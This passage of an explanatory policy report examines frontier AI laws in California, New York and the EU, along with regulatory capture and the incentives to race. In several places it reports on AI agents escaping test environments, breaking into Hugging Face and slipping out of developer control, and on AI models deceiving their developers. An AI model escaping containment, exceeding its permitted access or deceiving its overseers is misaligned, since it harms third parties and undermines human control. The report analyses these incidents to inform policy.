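The main objection, which Amodei partly concedes, is that a company has the most influence on its rivals' standards when it leads, but to lead it must build more capable models, which speeds up everyone else. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better practice. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he believes that even the best practice in the industry is inadequate. He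 adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still raise its rivals' standards, so Anthropic needn't be first.

The two sides disagree about what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The 14-day waiting period is a more practical test because it is specific and burdensome, and no law requires it. If OpenAI and Google adopt one at least as long, Amodei's theory will have passed a harder test than any so far. If they do not, Anthropic will have to decide how much longer than its rivals it is willing to wait.

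## Do binding AI laws change companies' incentives, and do companies change the laws?

A company can abandon a voluntary commitment as soon as keeping it hurts its business, but it can't abandon a legal duty unless it gets the law weakened. California and New York have turned some of the AI companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties, and companies on both sides of the debate helped shape those laws.

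### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The developer must also summarise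 its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and forbids misleading statements about whether it has done so. The law sets no minimum level of safety for models. The developer can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

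New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). She signed the amended version in March 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. A new office in New York's financial regulator will be able to write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

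| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek penalties | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |

Hochul's amendments cut New York's penalties, which were previously $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed a transparency law for frontier developers.

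### A penalty worth 13 minutes of revenue

The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, and enough to cover New York's $3 million penalty about every 40 minutes.

These sums are far too small to change the outcome of a race. In the worked version of Han and colleagues' model, careful developers gained the advantage only when the expected penalty exceeded about 21 per cent of the prize. If the prize were just one year of OpenAI's revenue ($40 billion), the expected penalty would have to be more than $8 billion. Even if the state detected every violation, that would take over 8,000 maximum fines under SB 53.

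To deter a violation, a fine only has to exceed what the developer gains from it. SB 53 sets the same maximum fine, $1 million, for failing to publish a risk summary and for releasing a model that the developer's own framework says to hold back. That may be enough to make a large developer publish a summary, which costs little to write, but it is not enough to make a developer hold back a valuable model.

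Enforceable promises may also discourage companies from making demanding ones. Under SB 53, a developer that promises to stop training at a certain level of risk can now face a penalty for carrying on, while one that promises only to "consider" the risk is less likely to be penalized, so companies have a reason to prefer vague language. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. It gave competition as its reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law played a part.

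### What else gives the laws force

SB 53 had its first public test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said its framework's wording was ambiguous. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

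Outsiders have few ways to check such an accusation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the attorney general to rely on news reports, tips and suspicion. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of SB 53 supports this claim. Members of the public cannot sue over a violation, although employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting one, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

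That protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they speak to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October may well have held qualifying jobs, but one of them said the dispute was about how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators. Other employment laws may still apply.

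Older laws may matter more to a company's finances. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking for two and a half days. It also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

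Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI $200,000, or less than three minutes of revenue. But courts can count many more violations than that. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works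 and to make it give up profits from the practices he challenges. Losing the profits from carelessness would change a developer's incentives far more than a fixed fine would.

Disclosure can have legal force even where the penalty for failing to disclose is small, because a prosecutor can compare a developer's public description of its safeguards with what happened. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes two further investigations, one by the Federal Trade Commission into several AI companies and one by attorneys general from 15 states into OpenAI. All this enforcement followed an incident, so it is weak evidence of whether officials would act against a risky developer that had not yet had one.

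Supporters of SB 53 never expected it to control companies on its own. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as gathering evidence for later laws, because regulating too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California's first official summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much evidence the law has produced.

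### Which federal proposals would make speed less profitable?

Anthropic supported the state transparency laws and has since argued that they are no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from June 2026, would let the US government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would need independent evaluations. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. A hypothetical penalty of 1 per cent of revenue would cost a company of OpenAI's size about $400 million, 400 times the maximum under SB 53.

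In November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would include the 60-to-90-day wait before a developer uses a new frontier model in its own AI research. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

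| Measure | Effect on the reward for speed |
|---|---|
| Published frameworks and risk assessments | Indirect, through customers, staff and lawsuits |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Indirect, but makes violations easier to detect |
| Penalties based on revenue | Reduces the profit from a violation that the government detects |
| Power to block a release | Can remove the profit from rushing out an unsafe model |
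| Waiting period before use in AI research | Slows every covered developer |
| Ban on superintelligence | Removes the largest prize, if the government can enforce it |

Audits and evaluators do little by themselves, but better detection allows a smaller fine to deter the same violation.

A power to block releases affects incentives more directly, because finishing first is worth little to a developer that cannot sell the result. But a developer can benefit from a model without releasing it. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company. If a federal law used the same definition, a developer could still use a blocked model internally to build the next one.

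The waiting period addresses this internal use. Suppose a developer produces a new model every four months and needs each one to begin work on the next. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. The actual delay would be shorter because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. Developers would also still have some incentive to race, since the first to finish training would be the first to finish waiting. The main advantage of a mandatory wait over a voluntary one is that no covered developer falls behind another by complying.

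A ban on superintelligence would in principle reduce the pressure to race more than any of these measures, but officials would need a definition they could apply before anyone had built the prohibited system. Amodei opposes a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### The theory of regulatory capture

The companies affected by these proposals will influence whether they pass. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit. Companies want things only governments can provide, such as subsidies or barriers against new competitors, and they can offer politicians money and votes in return. Each company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while the cost to each member of the public is usually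 too small to be worth fighting.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many trucks on farms tended to allow heavier trucks. Limits were lower where railways carried freight over short distances, since trucks threatened those railways most. The pattern suggested that limits depended on the influence of farmers and railways as well as on what the roads could bear.

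Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explained why industries rarely get everything they want. Suppose a politician controls a price p, which determines an industry's profit π. The politician's support, M(p, π), falls as the price rises, because consumers are annoyed, and grows with profit, because the industry is grateful. The politician does best where a small change in price gains as much support from one side as it loses from the other:

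∂M/∂p + (∂M/∂π)(dπ/dp) = 0

Near the price that maximises profit, a slight cut barely reduces the industry's profit but still pleases consumers. A politician who wants votes will therefore set the price below that level. The same reasoning applies to how lax AI rules are. When voters become more worried about AI, the politician's best choice is a stricter rule, even if companies lobby as hard as before.

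Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), proposed a stricter test for capture than whether a rule suits an industry. A person alleging capture should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation.

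### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law is a case to which this test can be applied. In 2024 the legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes both bills.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
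| Safety measures | Reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| Emergency shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Updating which models the law covers | A new state board | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
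| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees responsible for managing the most serious risks |
| Public computing cluster for research | Planned | Planned |

Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train could have reached $100 million. It would have applied to models that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 instead penalises a failure to disclose, report or follow the framework. It kept SB 1047's reporting duties but dropped almost every provision that would have made a dangerous release unprofitable.

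Legislators also scaled back SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. The committee lists the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope, and made the assessments of internal models confidential. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended.

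One of the legislators' cuts, which limited certain categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, mattered within a year. Under the final text, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase the danger. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report it unless it fell into the deception category, but the company disclosed it anyway.

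On Carpenter and Moss's test, there is strong evidence that the bill shifted and that industry pressed for this, because the legislature's own staff recorded the changes and the reason for them. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. It is more debatable what the public interest required. An audit can cost a lot and reveal little, as the chemical industry found, and in 2024 there was little evidence about which precautions worked.

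Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 is only partly convincing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, but he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. His call for rules based on evidence was a better argument, because a transparency law can help supply that evidence. SB 53 was still an improvement on having no law, so weak capture describes the outcome better than strong capture.

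Newsom changed his position in September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation. He ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require outside evaluations, independent checks on safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies, with proposals due by 16 November. SB 1047 had contained some of these measures (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Newsom also wanted companies to report more kinds of loss of control. That month he signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

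A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by "about two years". This is a guess, since the bill never became law, but it is plausible because California lost these provisions and later revived them. Peltzman's theory would predict the reversal, since voters had become more alarmed, but so would the simpler explanation that Newsom learned from events.

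### How companies influence the rules

Lobbying on a bill is the most visible way companies influence policy, but probably not the most common. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as regulatory capture in the United States, which companies were seeking influence, and how. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

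Fifteen of the 17 interviewees described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, nine companies' control of information, and seven influence over the news media. Seven also said that officials may defer to companies because of their status. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for research.

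The study identifies channels of influence but does not measure how much each one changed policy. Seventeen interviews are too few to represent the field, and an expert who sees a company fund a university laboratory may not know whether the money altered the laboratory's findings. The results still help explain why lobbying records show only part of companies' influence. A company that persuades officials to think of AI policy as a matter of disclosure may never need to lobby against a ban on releases.

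Company influence is hard to separate from ordinary expert advice because companies and regulators recruit from the same small group of people, some of whom may hope to work for the other side one day. SB 53 drew on a report from a group that Newsom set up after his veto, and one of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic. Among the other people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has gone to OpenAI and another to the California emergency office that receives companies' incident reports. These moves don't show that anyone slanted their advice.

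A larger survey suggests how much harm weak rules could allow. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. On a scale where 5 is catastrophic, the experts rated the severity of competitive races between developers or states at 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and above the other 22 risks.

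The experts estimated, on average, a 16.6 per cent chance that if governments and companies carried on as usual, racing would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures in place, racing was no longer among the five risks they put above 10 per cent. They therefore seem to think policy can reduce this danger considerably. These are averages of personal judgements, though, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies.

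The experts also said that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing the risks, while users and the public were the most vulnerable to them. Stigler's theory predicts that regulation will serve users and the public badly, because they are numerous and poorly organised.

### When Boeing certified its own aircraft

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Anthropic's June proposal, recommends the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for AI regulation. Frontier models, like airliners, would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Aviation's safety record is a good argument for this approach, though the Boeing 737 MAX shows how it can go wrong.

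The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify much of the work on its behalf. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and wanted it to handle so much like older 737s that their pilots would not need simulator training. Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each plane it sold to Southwest Airlines if regulators required such training.

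The MAX's larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". Some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had known about problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed an industry-backed law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

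Boeing paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, and the crashes cost it more than $20 billion in compensation, lost orders and the grounding of the fleet. Those losses were clear only in hindsight, while the pressure from Airbus and the promise to Southwest were immediate. Large liabilities deter a company only if its decision-makers believe an accident is likely enough to worry about.

Congress tightened aircraft certification in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, and face penalties if their managers interfere with employees who act for the agency. The FAA has to approve those employees itself, and has to review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates critical work. But two years later, after Boeing lobbied for relief, Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX from the law's deadline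 for modern cockpit alerts. In September 2025 the FAA gave Boeing back part of its authority to certify that individual new planes are safe to fly.

An AI regulator would probably depend on companies even more, because few people outside them have worked on the largest models. Amodei would allow private organisations to evaluate models under government supervision. If a developer chose and paid its evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to be lenient, much as Boeing's employees did. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. It would still need enough of its own experts to notice a poor evaluation.

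### Rules that keep competitors out

Companies can also gain from strict rules. In October 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This suspicion has a basis in Stigler's theory that established companies use regulation to keep out newcomers. The economist Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such companies often have sincere allies. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers welcomed because it closed their legal competitors.

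When regulation favours large companies, it usually does so through fixed costs. If testing and audits cost every covered developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $40 billion spends about 0.01 per cent. A licensing system would be even harder on newcomers if officials relied on the leading companies to define what counts as a safe model.

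The AI laws passed so far provide little support for this charge. California raised its revenue threshold, which exempts more small competitors, and New York adopted the same threshold. Anthropic's federal proposal would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. These limits protect start-ups but not well-funded challengers, including companies that give away their models and earn little from them. Anthropic's rules would also be easier to meet for a company that already has testing and security teams.

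There is better evidence for the opposite charge, that industry weakens the rules. California's committee recorded the provisions that legislators removed in response to opposition, and New York's penalties fell by 90%. Both charges could be right at different times. Companies that opposed a strict law may defend it once they have paid to comply, particularly if it makes it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

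### Campaign money and voters

The AI industry has funded both sides of the campaign over AI regulation, though not equally. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

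Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well. AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local contests. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

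The election results are evidence that a large campaign fund is not enough to determine AI policy. They are weaker evidence that voters demanded strict rules for frontier models, because a national swing towards one party defeats many candidates regardless of who pays for their advertising. Groups on both sides may also have backed candidates they expected to win. Voters' worries about jobs and electricity bills could produce laws that don't address dangerous models.

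Public alarm can nevertheless outweigh a government's financial interest in the industry. AI investment helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, and Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for half of the venture capital behind it, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state still sued OpenAI. In Peltzman's terms, voters' worry had grown enough to outweigh some of what the companies could offer.

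Transformer considered strong federal legislation much more likely after the election, but any bill the new Congress passes will need President Trump's signature. In September he called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", and less than two weeks later he hosted the companies at the White House for an accord that left them to regulate themselves.

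## Does competition between governments weaken AI rules?

Legislators who write AI rules answer to voters and companies at home, but they also compete with other governments by setting rules partly to attract or keep business. This is called regulatory competition. A company that dislikes a rule can move, expand elsewhere, or threaten to do either. The government then risks losing jobs, tax revenue and, in the case of AI, military and economic power. If officials believe the threat, they may relax the rule, enforce it gently or never propose it. The company's influence is hard to detect because a threat can change a law without any company leaving.

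### How a strict rule can spread

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite process, which he called the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). In 1970 Congress let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers would not give up such a large market, so they built cars that met its limits, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level. German carmakers, which already sold cars in California, supported stricter limits in Europe, where many of their rivals had not yet learned to meet them.

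In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the European Union (EU) and called it the Brussels effect. She gave five conditions for it. The market must be large, and its officials must want strict rules and be able to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. And companies must find it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than to make a separate version for the strict market.

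| | Rules tend to loosen when | Strict rules tend to spread when |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers | Companies located in the territory | Products sold in the territory |
| The market is | Small enough to abandon | Too large to abandon |
| A separate version is | Cheap | Expensive |

Whether AI rules meet the last condition depends on the duty they impose. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities can use the results in every market, so a European testing requirement can raise standards elsewhere at little extra cost. A duty to wait is easier to confine to one place. If the EU imposed a six-week review on a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue there, delaying the new model everywhere would hold up all of its sales, while delaying it only in the EU would hold up a fifth of them. Developers do split the market this way. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold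 its Llama models that handle images as well as text from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Brussels effect should therefore spread testing requirements more readily than mandatory delays.

### Delaware and the market for company law

US companies can choose which state's law governs relations between their managers and shareholders without moving any employees, so competition between governments should be unusually strong in company law.

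In the 1890s New Jersey attracted large companies with a permissive law, and Delaware copied much of it in 1899. New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913 and companies left for Delaware. Most did not return when New Jersey reversed the changes a few years later. Delaware has about 0.3 per cent of the US population but is now the legal home of about two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies. The tax it charges them supplies more than a fifth of its budget.

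The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that competition between US states to attract incorporations was a race to the bottom, because managers choose where to incorporate and prefer laws that protect them from shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company if the law protected them poorly, so managers who wanted to raise money had a reason to choose a state with good laws.

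The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines (2001) compared companies' market value with the cost of replacing their assets between 1981 and 1996, and found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar ones elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that only small companies had this advantage and that it disappeared after 1996. Bebchuk and Cohen (2003) found that states whose laws protected managers from hostile takeovers kept more of their local companies, which supports Cary's argument.

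Delaware still responds when companies threaten to leave. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas. In March 2025, while other companies were considering the same move, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit a controlling shareholder.

Winter's reply is much weaker for AI. Shareholders can protect themselves by paying less for shares in a badly governed company, but the people most exposed to an AI accident may have no dealings with the developer.

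### Do factories flee environmental rules?

Moving a factory costs much more than changing a company's legal home. Michael Greenstone (2002) used 1.75 million observations of US plants to compare counties that had met federal air-quality standards with counties that had failed them and so faced stricter rules. Between 1972 and 1987, the counties with stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably went to other US counties, which would make the national loss smaller.

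Rema Hanna (2010) followed US multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and estimated that the same clean-air rules led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that such effects are real but small compared with other influences on trade and investment.

David Konisky (2007) used records of US states' environmental enforcement from 1985 to 2000 to study how governments respond to each other, whereas the studies above measure how companies respond to rules. States adjusted their enforcement towards that of the states they competed with for investment, sometimes by tightening it and sometimes by relaxing it.

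### What Europe requires of AI developers now

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers its AI in the EU, so a company can't avoid the act just by moving its offices elsewhere. The act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, including those of the frontier developers.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The act presumes that models above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu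 adds that they must test their models adversarially, which means trying to make the models misbehave.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). For a company with OpenAI's revenue of about $40 billion a year, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue, compared with 13 minutes of revenue under California's law. The EU maximum is only about a seventh of the penalty needed in the worked race model if the prize were one year's revenue. The Commission can also order a provider to take a model off the European market, which may worry a developer more than a fine.

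A law passed in July 2026 delayed some of the act's other duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain harmful uses, such as some forms of manipulation | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 |
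| Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

The EU duties most relevant to frontier developers are in force. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply with them, but Meta refused. This is some evidence of a Brussels effect, but a modest one, because the signatories had already published safety frameworks before the duties began.

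The Commission's AI Office began enforcement in late August by sending formal requests about safety to around ten companies with the most advanced models, some of them Chinese, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. If the EU cannot check those declarations, it lacks the enforcement capacity that Bradford's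 theory requires.

### Why Europe delayed the high-risk rules

Three explanations for the delay are that technical standards were not ready, that companies lobbied for it, and that European governments feared falling behind the United States and China.

The standards were late. The Commission had requested them in 2023, and they were still unfinished when it proposed the delay in November 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). National governments were late too. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point for enforcement, a step due the previous August. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives both problems as reasons for the delay. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU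 still pushing for regulatory pause* reports that Denmark's digital minister had made the same case in October 2025, asking what the point of the rules was if companies could not comply, though she also wanted to reduce burdens on industry.

The companies' request helps to separate these explanations. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Silicon Canals reports that they wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission replied that "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time that August. The 2026 law left those duties in place and mainly delayed the high-risk rules, which depended on the missing standards. Its other delays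 were smaller, such as the four extra months it gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market to start marking their output as AI-generated.

The EU kept its duties on general-purpose models. The 2026 law gave the AI Office wider powers to supervise their developers, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). If fear of losing AI investment had determined which rules the EU cut, it should have cut these duties first, because frontier developers have the most to offer a government and can withhold their models. The duties also remained despite pressure from abroad. Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025) cites reports that the US mission to the EU lobbied against the code of practice, and that technology companies had spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels that year.

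But the law also made changes that late standards don't explain. It permanently weakened a duty to make sure that staff understand AI, extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and exempted machinery from the direct application of the act. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties should start once it confirmed that standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The duties will wait until December 2027 even if the standards arrive sooner.

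Competition with other economies explains these changes better. The Council of the EU's statement announcing the law's adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and traces it to two reports on Europe's economy, one by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. The proposal was also part of a programme to cut administrative burdens by 25 per cent for all businesses by 2029, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Euronews (2025) reported that Draghi asked for a pause only in the high-risk rules.

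Lobbying by European industry could also explain which companies got relief. Machinery makers gained an exemption, while the duties on general-purpose models, most of which come from US companies, remained. A government competing for investment has less to lose from rules that fall mainly on foreign companies. Mistral counts against this explanation, because it is a French company that signed the letter and still faces the duties.

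On balance, the lack of standards best explains why Europe delayed the high-risk duties but not those on general-purpose models, and it would probably have forced some delay even without foreign rivals. The wish to be more competitive better explains why lawmakers made other cuts permanent, though those cuts were limited. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had mostly gained time.

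### The US fight over state laws

In the United States, the dispute is about preemption, in which a national law stops states from making their own rules. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that a second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed.

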